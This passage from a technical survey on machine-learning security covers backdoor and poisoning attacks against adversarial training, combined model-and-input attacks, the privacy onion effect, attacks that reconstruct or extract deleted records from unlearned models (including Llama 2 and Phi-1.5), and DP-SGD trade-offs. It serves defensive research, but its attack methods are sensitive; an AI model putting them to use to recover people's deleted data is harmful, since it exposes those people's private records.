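Each clean picture lies within the perturbation budget of its poisoned version, so it is one of the alterations that adversarial training covers. The adversarial loss is the highest loss over these alterations, so the loss on the clean picture can't exceed it.

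In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker and the defender each had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on clean data but only 9.4% to 61.4% on data poisoned by six attacks. Adversarial training on the poisoned data gave 82.8% to 86.7%, close to its 85.2% on clean data. Random noise of the same size gave little protection, so adversarial training's search for harmful alterations mattered.

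This doesn't contradict Weng and colleagues, because the theorem limits the loss only on clean pictures. A model can classify those well and still give the attacker's chosen label when the attacker adds a trigger to a picture at test time.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate even when no data is poisoned. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50, a common image network. A developer who worries only about poisoned data might do better to train on a smaller clean dataset.

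Tao and colleagues' inequality guarantees a low clean loss only if the adversarial loss on the poisoned data is low, and an attacker can try to raise that loss as well. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reported poisons that made several kinds of adversarial training ineffective.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues then showed in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023) that this was possible even when the defender's budget matched the attacker's. Their poisons "entangle" the features in the training data, which makes the data less useful with or without adversarial training. With both budgets at 8/255, the poisons lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.3%, about seven times as much as earlier attacks. Wen and colleagues compare the damage to throwing away 83% of the training data. Tao and colleagues'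 theorem still holds, but its upper limit is too high to protect the model.

### Attacks on both the model and the input

An attacker who supplies a poisoned model can also alter the inputs it later receives. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied this combination because many developers build on pretrained models from sources they can't fully check. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, and on images of traffic signs and skin lesions.

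The two methods reinforced each other. On the skin-lesion classifier, with each method limited to a fifth of its full strength, altering the input alone gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis an average confidence of about 25%, and poisoning the model alone gave about 40%. Using both raised it above 80%. A small amount of one method also greatly reduced how much of the other the attacker needed. On traffic signs, an input alteration of 5% of the usual size cut the poisoned model's errors on other inputs by almost half, which made the tampering harder to notice.

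Pang and colleagues then tried to clean the poisoned models with adversarial training. On images of skin lesions, this reduced the success rate of ordinary PGD attacks to below 40%, but the combined attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time, even though its maximum alteration was about one thirtieth as large. A developer who tested the retrained model only with PGD would have greatly underestimated the danger.

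### Defending against both

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) surveyed pairs of defences and marked robustness to evasion and robustness to poisoning as "aligned", meaning a developer can combine them effectively. They reason that both defences suppress outliers, and cite two methods designed to provide both kinds of robustness in a single training procedure.

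The survey's classification concerns whether defences against evasion and backdoors can work together, whereas Weng and colleagues measured a cross-risk effect, namely how defending only against evasion affects backdoors. A procedure designed for both goals may succeed where adversarial training alone fails. The argument about outliers is less convincing for clean-label stickers, because a trigger on half the pictures in a class is hardly an outlier in that class. It fits better with another finding in the survey, that adversarial training can suppress backdoors that model owners plant to prove ownership.

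Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, describe a training procedure adapted to poisoning. It creates poisons during training and adds them to the batches, so the model learns to resist them. They report that it balances protection and performance better than either DP-SGD or ordinary adversarial training.

Much less is known about the reverse effect, whether removing a backdoor changes a model's resistance to evasion. Weng and colleagues found that this resistance varied little between models with different triggers, which suggests that the backdoor itself may not affect it much. The method of removal could matter more, because retraining a robust model on pictures without adversarial alterations may reduce its robustness.

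Weng and colleagues recommend adversarial training followed by Neural Cleanse as a quick way to resist both adversarial and backdoor attacks. But they report only backdoor success for the repaired models, not accuracy on adversarial examples, so their results don't show whether the adversarial robustness survived the repair. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) aims for a defence built for both attacks from the start, which would avoid the separate repair. Developers who repair an existing model can check whether it lost robustness by running the same PGD test before and after.

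## Removing risky or unwanted training data

Developers may delete outliers (training records unlike the rest) because they might be poisoned or because an attacker could easily tell that they were in the training data. In machine unlearning, developers remove a record and its influence on the model because someone asked them to, often under a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Both kinds of deletion can expose people whose records remain, and unlearning can also expose the person who requested the removal.

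### The privacy onion effect

If only a small share of records is easy to attack, deleting those records should solve most of the problem. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Researchers trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and ran the membership inference attack LiRA on them. Each picture's exposure score was the share of models for which LiRA correctly identified whether the model had trained on it. The researchers deleted the 5,000 pictures with the highest scores, which were mostly atypical or mislabelled. They then trained new models on the other 45,000 and repeated the attack.

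On CIFAR-10, LiRA originally identified 1.5% of all members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It identified only 0.1% of members among the 45,000 less exposed pictures, so this was the rate to expect after the deletion. The actual rate was 0.6%, six times the expected rate. Carlini and colleagues don't count the newly exposed pictures.

The deletion reduced the average risk from 1.5% to 0.6% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. But the people who stayed in the data became about six times as exposed as before. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another.

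They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Noise in the scores.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures were the same in both.
- **A smaller dataset.** Deleting 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 least exposed ones, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Spare capacity.** Deleting outliers might free up room in the network to memorise other pictures. Carlini and colleagues filled this room with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, but the remaining CIFAR-10 pictures were still exposed.
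- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate pictures from CIFAR-10.

Deleting the pictures in 50 rounds of 100, with new scores each time, also made almost no difference to the result.

### Why memorisation depends on the other records

A record's memorisation score depends partly on how well a model does when trained without that record, which depends on what else is in the data. Suppose a dataset contains three photographs of frogs on red leaves. A model trained without one of them can still recognise it from the other two, so that photograph's score is low. If a developer deletes the other two, the model may recognise the remaining photograph only by memorising it, so its score rises.

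Carlini and colleagues found evidence for this in ten non-duplicate pictures whose exposure had risen most. Deleting all 5,000 outliers raised the average membership advantage on these pictures from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting just the 25 most influential pictures for each one produced more than half of that increase. A few similar outliers had been protecting each picture, which also explains why unrelated CIFAR-100 pictures gave no protection.

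The effect was much weaker for ordinary pictures. For ten chosen at random, deleting the 25 most influential pictures raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42. For ten that had seemed safe, it rose from 0.02 to 0.14 on average and to 0.22 in some cases. A privacy audit that finds a record safe may therefore become outdated when other people withdraw their data. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could request deletions to expose a particular person, although this would require control over records similar to that person's.

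These experiments selected pictures by their exposure to membership inference. A filter against poisoning relies on other signs, such as unusual internal activations, so it may delete different pictures. The onion effect should still occur if the filter removes many of the same atypical pictures. Duddu and colleagues say that outlier removal "arguably" increases the risk of membership inference, and they report a similar effect for attribute inference, where deleting memorised outliers makes new records vulnerable.

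### Outlier filters and minority groups

Outlier detectors are designed to find rare records, and the records of a small ethnic or age group are rare by definition. *FairOD* (2020) shows that a minority group's outlier scores rise as the majority grows relative to it. A detector can therefore flag members of the minority only because there are few of them.

*Picket* (2020) tests this more directly for filters that remove corrupted training data. It measures the share of each group's clean records that survives filtering in two demographic datasets, Adult and Marketing. With Picket's own filter, these shares differed by less than five percentage points between majority and minority for most attributes, while other filters favoured the majority on some attributes. Even a five-point difference can matter, because a filter that kept 95% of the majority's clean records and 90% of the minority's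 would remove the minority's clean records at twice the rate.

A higher deletion rate gives reason to expect that the final model will treat the group worse, but doesn't prove it. If Feldman is right that models must memorise rare cases to classify them accurately, deleting those cases should do the most harm to the groups they come from.

However, some outliers are mistakes. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) studied a method that trains a model twice, giving extra weight the second time to examples that the first model got wrong. Removing outliers from these examples improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, possibly in part because the outliers included wrongly labelled examples. Results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, were mixed. Developers can check for harm by comparing how often clean records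 are deleted from each group, then comparing the retrained model's accuracy on each group.

### Comparing a model before and after deletion

Exact unlearning, the most thorough form, retrains the model from scratch without the deleted record. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead, which takes less compute but may leave traces of the record. Even exact unlearning creates a privacy problem, because an attacker with access to both the old and new models could compare them to learn about the deleted record.

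Suppose a hospital's model predicts which of three drug doses suits a patient. An attacker queries the model with two people's records before and after a deletion from its training data. The probabilities below are made up.

| Record | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Change in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted from the training data | 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 | −0.14 |
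| Never in the training data | 0.60, 0.26, 0.14 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.00 |

The first set of answers barely differs between the two people. The change suggests that the first person's record was in the hospital's data and has since been removed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, automated the comparison of a model's outputs before and after records are deleted. Their attacker needs only the output probabilities of both versions and a separate dataset to train shadow models. The attacker retrains the shadow models without certain known records, then trains a classifier to recognise the changes that a deletion causes.

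The table gives some of their results after a single record is deleted. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Insta-NY is a dataset of 19,215 records with 169 features each.

| Data and model | Overfitting gap | Attack on the original model only | Attack on both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 1.9 points | 0.497 | 0.882 |
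| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 6.9 points | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 46.5 points | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 38.3 points | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| MNIST, small neural network | 0.3 points | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The decision tree is the most worrying case, because it hardly overfitted and ordinary membership inference failed against it. Chen and colleagues think decision trees are vulnerable because deleting one record can change a tree's structure. The MNIST network leaked almost no information, so the danger depends heavily on the model and data. These scores are also averages, which can hide a high risk to a few people.

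The attacker doesn't need data from exactly the same source. When Chen and colleagues trained the attack on New York data and used it against decision trees trained on Los Angeles data, the score fell only from 0.944 to 0.931.

### Reconstructing the deleted record

An attacker who can see a model's parameters from before and after a record was deleted may be able to recover that record without knowing anything about it in advance. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed this for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of a person's features by a weight and adding the results.

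Let β⁺ be the weights before the deletion and β⁻ the weights after exact retraining. If the deleted person has features x and true answer y, then

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) x

The matrix C describes how the features vary together in the original training data, with an adjustment for any penalty on large weights. The bracket is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. Unless this error is zero, multiplying the change in weights by C therefore gives the person's features, all scaled by the same unknown number.

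The attacker can estimate C, up to scale, from public data of the same kind. The scale is easy to find because linear models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone. In a made-up example with age, weekly working hours and the constant, the calculation gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.02). Dividing by the last number gives (40, 25, 1), so the deleted person was 40 years old and worked 25 hours a week.

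On American census data from three states, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly. The membership-inference attack LiRA did little better than guessing against linear models trained on the same data, so the deletion created a serious risk where there had been almost none. Bertran and colleagues also recovered recognisable pictures from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The models were simple, either linear or linear after a fixed transformation of the pictures, and those for CIFAR-10 were only 40% to 50% accurate. For some support vector machines, the reconstruction attack did no better than picking the public record whose prediction changed most after the deletion.

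*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) proposes attacks on deep networks that try to recover information about the deleted data itself, not only whether it was in the training set.

### Tests on larger models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extracted deleted text from two language models, Phi-1.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned each model on a set of passages, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the same set without the 10% to be deleted. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and could see both fine-tuned versions' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).

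The attack favours tokens that were more likely under the original model than under the retrained one. With the setting used for Phi-1.5, a token's score is its original probability squared, divided by its new probability. For example, if a token's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after deletion, its score is 0.30² / 0.10 = 0.90. A token whose probability stays at 0.40 scores 0.40² / 0.40 = 0.40. The attack picks the first token, although the second was more likely under the original model. It also excludes tokens that were extremely unlikely under the original model, because these would make the text incoherent.

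The table shows how often the attacker recovered the second half of a deleted passage exactly.

| Text collection | Phi-1.5, original only | Phi-1.5, both models | Llama 2, original only | Llama 2, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 10.1% | 22.4% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | 7.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | 6.9% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Attackers could extract only 0.4% to 1.3% of the passages from the retrained models alone, so retraining worked well against anyone who hadn't kept the original model. Attackers who had kept it could extract more because of the deletion, but much of the leak came from the original model. The deletion helped them less when the original model had memorised more.

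Deletion can also affect people who never asked for it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who requests a deletion, then queries the models from before and after it about somebody else's record. A model tends to stay confident about records that remain in its training data, while its confidence on records it has never seen shifts more, so here a larger shift suggests that the record was not used in training. The paper reports that comparing the two models reveals more about whether a record was in the training data than querying either model alone.

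Chen and colleagues had found only a slight effect of this kind on Insta-NY, with scores below 0.6, when they deleted one record. Xue and colleagues illustrated the effect by deleting 5% of CIFAR-10. A larger deletion changes the model more, which may partly explain the difference in results.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses the cause of these leaks. It limits each record's influence on the model regardless of what other records are in the data, so deleting similar records can't remove a person's protection.

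Chen and colleagues trained both versions of the Insta-NY logistic regression with DP-SGD. The attack's score fell from about 0.97 to between 0.51 and 0.52 with ε = 4.64, and to about 0.5 or slightly below with ε = 0.7. The protection at ε = 4.64 is weaker than the result suggests, because one record can still multiply the probability of an outcome by about 100. The test doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

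The deleted record affects only the first training run, but a record that remains affects both runs, so its privacy losses add up with each retraining. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that differential privacy also reduces accuracy. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a defence against reconstruction but didn't test it.

### Withholding a model or its probabilities

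Most attacks that compare the model before and after data removal fail if the attacker can't query the original model. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that access to both models is sometimes impractical. A provider can stop serving the old version, but can't recall downloaded weights or answers an attacker has already saved. Some users also want to query both versions to check that the provider deleted their data.

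Some attacks don't require access to the original model. The onion effect exposes records in the retrained model, and *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) lists an attack on retained data in which the attacker chooses what to delete and sees only the unlearned model.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes another example, an attack on language models that have learned to refuse questions about deleted material. The attacker sees only the unlearned model's text answers and has some of the retained data. The attacker tries names in reusable question templates and looks for the strongest refusals, which show where the sensitive material was. The attacker can then reconstruct the questions that the developer wanted the model to forget.

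Providers can also reveal less with each answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, publishing only the highest probability barely weakened the attack, while publishing only the predicted label reduced it to roughly random guessing. They warn that an attacker may recover much of the missing information with many queries. Temperature scaling, which softens the probabilities, lowered the attack's score on Insta-NY from about 0.97 to between 0.61 and 0.65.

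### Deleting in batches

If a provider deletes several records at once, their effects on the model mix together. On Insta-NY, deleting 10 of 5,000 records (0.2%) together lowered the attack's score from 0.972 to 0.842. Deleting records in batches therefore adds some privacy, but people must wait longer for their deletion.

In linear regression, batching deletions helps because the change in weights then reveals only a sum of the deleted records, each multiplied by the new model's error on it. An attacker who knows none of the records can't easily separate them. But an attacker who submitted all but one of the deletion requests can calculate their own records' contributions, subtract them and recover the remaining person's features.

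Batching helped less with language models, where Wu and colleagues found that the size of the deleted set had only a minor effect on extraction. Batching also doesn't prevent the onion effect. Carlini and colleagues found almost the same exposure whether they deleted 5,000 pictures together or 100 at a time.

A provider can also split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each and average their predictions. When someone requests deletion, the provider retrains only the model for that person's shard. Chen and colleagues' attack was less successful against this method with five shards than against full retraining, probably because averaging dilutes the effect of one record. Sharding also reduces the computation needed for each deletion, so the provider has less reason to delay requests.

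## Differential privacy, evasion, poisoning and unequal accuracy

Differential privacy can prevent many of the leaks that deletion causes. The clipping and noise in DP-SGD can also make a classifier easier or harder to fool, often limit the effect of poisoned records, and tend to reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

### Private models and evasion

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on MNIST's handwritten digits with ordinary training and with DP-SGD, using an ε below 5. On clean digits, the ordinary model was 99.1% accurate and the private one 96.5%. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, accuracy fell to 80.4% for the ordinary model and 60.9% for the private one, widening the gap from 2.6 points to almost 20. At a budget of 0.3, both models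 failed almost completely.

The private model also did worse when nobody was attacking it. On digits with altered brightness, its accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary model. Its average accuracy across all the kinds of image damage tested, such as fog, blur and rotation, was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary model.

Tursynbek and colleagues traced the weakness to the shape of the model's decision boundary and loss surface. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's label changes, and an attacker only has to push a picture across it. DP-SGD reduced the average estimated distance to the boundary from 0.154 to 0.131, about 15%. The loss surface, which describes how the loss varies as the picture changes, was also rougher, and its strongest curvature was about 100 times as great. On CIFAR-10 the boundary was about 11% closer, but the private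 model was already 11 points less accurate on clean pictures, so they considered a comparison of accuracy under attack uninformative.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, explain how the noise in private training could make a model easier to attack. Each noisy update moves the parameters in a partly random direction. Over many steps these movements add up, and the network starts responding to patterns unrelated to the label, which an attacker can add to a picture. In their analysis, the noise's contribution to the upper limit on adversarial loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps at the same noise level doubles that contribution. Because this is only an upper limit, the analysis doesn't show that private training must weaken a model.

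### Gradient masking

Tursynbek and colleagues also found some evidence of the opposite. When they raised the clipping threshold C far enough, the private model seemed to resist strong attacks better. They suggested that the larger gradient noise might be helping.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that gradient masking can explain why differentially private models appear robust. In gradient masking, a model's gradients become useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples are still easy to find by other means. PGD gets stuck if the gradient is zero, so a test that relies on PGD will overstate the model's robustness.

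Boenisch and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST with various noise and clipping settings. Against some private versions of the first network, PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate. They then tried the boundary attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping the prediction wrong.

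The table shows how often the boundary attack succeeded with a small alteration (Euclidean length at most 1). The noise multiplier σ sets the noise relative to C.

| Training | First network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 1 | 22.6% | 36.3% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 65.2% |

Both private settings give the same ε, which depends on σ, the batch size and the number of steps, but not on C, although a larger C adds more noise in absolute terms. The first network's privacy guarantee therefore stayed the same while its robustness fell from nearly that of the ordinary network to almost none. When the attacker could make alterations twice as large, the private models with C = 1 were slightly harder to fool than the ordinary ones.

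In the worst cases, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes a model's prediction, also gave misleading results on these models. It needed larger alterations against three of them than against the ordinary model, which would normally suggest better robustness. But the boundary attack succeeded on 81% to 95% of digits against the same three models, compared with 19% against the ordinary model.

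A defence may be masking gradients if attacks do not succeed more often with more steps or a larger budget, if an attacker with white-box access does no better than one who sees only labels, or if adversarial examples made for a similar model work better than those made for the model itself.

### Tuning a private model for robustness

If C can change robustness without changing ε, a developer might be able to choose settings that give both privacy and robustness. Bu and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022). They took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and trained only its last layer, privately, with ε = 2. They searched for the clipping threshold and learning rate (the size of each update) that gave the best accuracy under attack, and compared these settings with ones chosen for clean accuracy.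 The last two columns of the table show accuracy under PGD.

| Model | Clean pictures | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% |
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% |

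The two private models have the same privacy guarantee, but one resists the stronger attack on 69% of pictures and the other on almost none. A developer who tunes only for clean accuracy, as most do, can easily end up with the less robust one. In a related experiment, raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 improved clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but cut accuracy under a 2/255 attack from 81.0% to 27.0%.

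Bu and Zhang attribute the benefit to clipping rather than noise. They analyse a simple two-class classifier in which one class varies more than the other. In ordinary training, the more varied class produces larger gradients, which move the decision boundary to where accuracy on unaltered inputs is highest. Strong clipping makes every record's gradient the same size, which moves the boundary to a position where the classifier is more robust to altered inputs.

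The attacks in the main comparison all use gradients, so gradient masking could make the private model look more robust than it is. Two results make this less likely. Attacks with many steps did slightly better than a single-step one, and the private model's accuracy fell to 39.6% at a budget of 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255, as it should if the gradients are useful. A boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, would be a more convincing test.

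The result may also depend on training only the last layer. When Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise smiles in CelebA, a large collection of face photographs, both the private and the ordinary model were only about 1% accurate at 2/255. They conclude that the private networks were almost as robust as the ordinary ones, but in this test both models had hardly any robustness. Under another attack, which limits the overall size of the alteration rather than the change to each pixel, the private model was 47.0% accurate and the ordinary one 66.9%. This 20-point gap was larger than the 12-point gap on clean pictures. Bu and Zhang hadn't tuned these models carefully for robustness, so better settings might have helped.

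Private training is no substitute for adversarial training, which gave the ordinary CIFAR-10 model 83.1% accuracy at 4/255. Combining the two gave 75.6% with ε = 2, better than private training alone. The combination is difficult because every adversarial example comes from a private record and so adds to that record's influence. Duddu and colleagues describe a method by Wu and others (2023) that limits this influence by averaging the gradients from several altered versions of a record before clipping, so the record still makes only one limited contribution. They also cite an experiment by Hayes and others (2022) in which combining the two training objectives made generalisation worse.

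### A few poisoned records

The limit that differential privacy places on one record's influence also holds for poisoned records. With δ = 0 this limit is a factor of e^ε, and an attacker who changes k records makes k such changes in a row, so the limits multiply:

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

This extension of the guarantee to several records is called group privacy. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can multiply the probability of a bad model by up to about 2.7, and a hundred by up to about 22,000. If a bad model had a one-in-a-million chance on clean data, its chance would be at most about three in a million with ten poisoned records and about 2% with a hundred.

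Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this into a limit on the attacker's success. Suppose the attacker wants the parameters to be close to some target, and J measures how far they are from it on average, so that J = 0 would be a perfect attack. Then

J after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × J before poisoning

To cut J to a tenth of its original value, the attacker must therefore change at least ln(10)/ε records, rounded up. This is 24 records for ε = 0.1 and three for ε = 1, but the attacker may need many more. Ma and colleagues found that their own attacks fell short of the theoretical limit, although stronger attacks may exist. They tested simpler private methods that add noise to the training objective or to the finished model, not DP-SGD.

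DP-SGD has a nonzero δ, an allowance for failure that weakens the protection further. This allowance also grows with k, to about 86 × δ for five records with ε = 1. With enough poisoned records, an attacker may be able to bring J all the way to zero, which is impossible when δ = 0.

These limits are of little use against most poisoning attacks that researchers test. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 means changing 500 images, so even ε = 0.1 gives a factor of e^50, which is too large to rule anything out.

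Even so, DP-SGD often reduces the damage from poisoning in practice. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that it did so even with settings that gave no meaningful privacy guarantee. The clipping and noise themselves must therefore have provided at least part of the protection.

Their explanation starts from the gradients of poisoned records. They laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses, labelled the results as dresses, and added 100 of them to Fashion-MNIST training data. The poisoned pictures produced longer gradients than clean ones, and the difference was larger when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data. A poisoned record with a gradient of length 8 can change the parameters as much as eight clean records with gradients of length 1. If the developer clips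 gradients to length 1, the poisoned record can change them only as much as one of those clean records.

Hong and colleagues tested linear models and neural networks on shopping records, clothing images and CIFAR-10. When the attacker flipped labels at random, DP-SGD halved the performance loss. It stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned record, and attackers who used several had to add more. It did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, but the researchers consider that attack unrealistic.

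A developer who uses DP-SGD against poisoning should test the clipping and noise settings against attacks, since ε is a poor guide to how well they protect the model. The settings may also keep the model from learning unusual records that the developer wants it to learn, such as those used for an ownership watermark.

### Why small groups lose more accuracy

Clean records can also have large gradients, especially if they are rare and the model still gets them wrong. Clipping then reduces their influence, just as it does for poisoned records.

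Suppose a training batch has 95 records from a common group and 5 from a rare one. The model already does well on the common group, so each common record has a gradient of length 1. Each rare record has a gradient of length 10 that points in a different direction.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the batch | 95 | 5 |
| Length of each gradient | 1 | 10 |
| Total pull before clipping | 95 | 50 |
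| Total pull after clipping at C = 1 | 95 | 5 |

Clipping cuts the rare group's share of the total pull from about a third to a twentieth. Noise makes this worse. If the noise in each direction has a typical size of 4, it is small compared with a pull of 95 but almost as large as a pull of 5.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov demonstrated the effect in 2019. According to Tursynbek and colleagues' summary, they found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for underrepresented classes, and that a privately trained gender classifier was much less accurate for Black people than for white people. They too attributed this to underrepresented groups having larger gradients, which clipping and noise weaken.

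Xu and Chen distinguish three causes of unequal accuracy in their two-layer network. A group does worse if clipping shortens its gradients more, if it makes up a smaller share of the data, or if its distinguishing features are weak compared with the noise. In their upper bound on a group's loss, the privacy-noise term is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. All else being equal, this term is ten times as large for a group a tenth the size. In their experiment with 450 artificial records in four groups, adding more noise increased the differences in loss between groups.

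Faint features can cause unequal accuracy even within one class. When Xu and Chen trained a model on MNIST with ε = 3, it classified most neat digits correctly, and the digits it got wrong were more often badly written. This is weak evidence on its own because they show only example pictures, with no count or comparison with an ordinary model.

Bu and Zhang's classifier for two classes suggests a link between robustness and unequal accuracy. Strong clipping moves its boundary towards the more varied class, so the model makes more mistakes on that class and fewer on the other. If the more varied class is a disadvantaged group, the setting that makes the model harder to fool would also make it less accurate for that group. A developer who tunes a private model for robustness should check its accuracy on each group.

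Some of the accuracy loss follows from the privacy guarantee itself. Suppose a model trained without an unusual patient's record would diagnose that patient correctly 10% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including the record can raise this to at most e × 10%, or about 27%, however the developer sets the clipping and noise. But if the data contain five such patients, the limit becomes e^5 × 10%, which is above 100% and so no longer restricts accuracy. For groups with dozens or hundreds of records, poor accuracy is more likely to result from the training method, which developers can change.

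### Variable clipping and exact fairness

Clipping less severely, even for only the group with long gradients, requires more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. In the example above, a threshold of 10 for the rare group would restore its pull to 50, but one rare record could then change the total by up to 10. The developer would therefore have to add ten times as much noise, raising the typical amount from 4 to 40. The rare group's pull would still be only 1.25 times the noise, while the common group's would fall from about 24 times the noise to 2.4 times.

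Variable clipping can correct the imbalance between groups, but it can't correct for the noise. It may still be worthwhile, because noise partly averages out over many steps, whereas clipping reduces the rare group's influence in the same way at every step. If the developer uses the private data to choose the clipping thresholds, that choice also needs privacy protection, or the thresholds could leak information.

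Developers can also add a fairness requirement to private training. Duddu and colleagues list about a dozen methods that change the training objective or algorithm to combine differential privacy with group fairness, and one that applies the two defences at different stages.

No training procedure can guarantee both exact fairness on every dataset and differential privacy at δ = 0, unless the model is useless. Suppose fairness means approving the same share of qualified loan applicants in two groups, measured on the training data, and a model approves 80 of 100 in each group. If the first group had one more qualified applicant whom the model approves, the shares would no longer be equal, at 81/101 and 80/100. A training procedure that is always exactly fair can therefore never produce this model from the larger dataset.

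With δ = 0, an outcome that is impossible on one dataset is also impossible on any dataset that differs by one record, because e^ε times zero is zero. The procedure therefore cannot produce this model from the original data either. The same argument rules out every model that would approve some possible applicants and reject others, since for each one there is an extra applicant whose addition to the data would make it unfair. Only models that give everyone the same answer remain.

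The argument doesn't rule out approximate fairness, which is usually all that developers need. It also doesn't strictly apply to DP-SGD, which has a nonzero δ.

### Public pretraining

Most private image classifiers with high accuracy now start from a model pretrained on public data. This model already has useful features, so private training needs fewer noisy steps. Xu and Chen cite a 2022 result by De and others that pretraining improved accuracy by 30% over private training from scratch, and a 2023 claim by Berrada and others that it also reduces the side effects of DP-SGD.

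The benefit depends on how closely the public data resemble the private data. To test this, Xu and Chen pretrained networks on upright pictures, then trained them privately on rotated ones and tested them on rotated ones too. The table gives their accuracy after private training.

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
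| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

The ResNet-18 was the most accurate model on upright CIFAR-10 pictures and the least accurate when they were rotated by 45° or more. In Xu and Chen's theory, pretraining can do more harm than good if the two datasets differ enough. But the table has no results for ordinary training on the same rotated pictures, so differential privacy may not have caused all of the decline.

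The experiment measures overall accuracy, not accuracy by group, but it suggests how pretraining could help some groups less than others. A group poorly represented in the public data gains less from the pretrained features and depends more on noisy private training. Xu and Chen note that more than 45% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and only 3% from China and India combined. A hospital in India that privately fine-tunes a model pretrained on ImageNet might therefore see a smaller benefit than the published results suggest.

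A ResNet-18 is small by 2026 standards, and Xu and Chen leave the theory of transformers, the design behind most large models, to future work. Larger pretrained models may have features that cover more groups, but developers would need to measure each group's accuracy before and after private training to find out.

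## Fairness constraints and attacks on models

DP-SGD tends to make a model less accurate for small groups. A group-fairness constraint works in the opposite direction by giving the records of a badly served group more influence on the model. This influence can expose those records to membership inference and make poisoned records more harmful.

### Equalised odds and demographic parity

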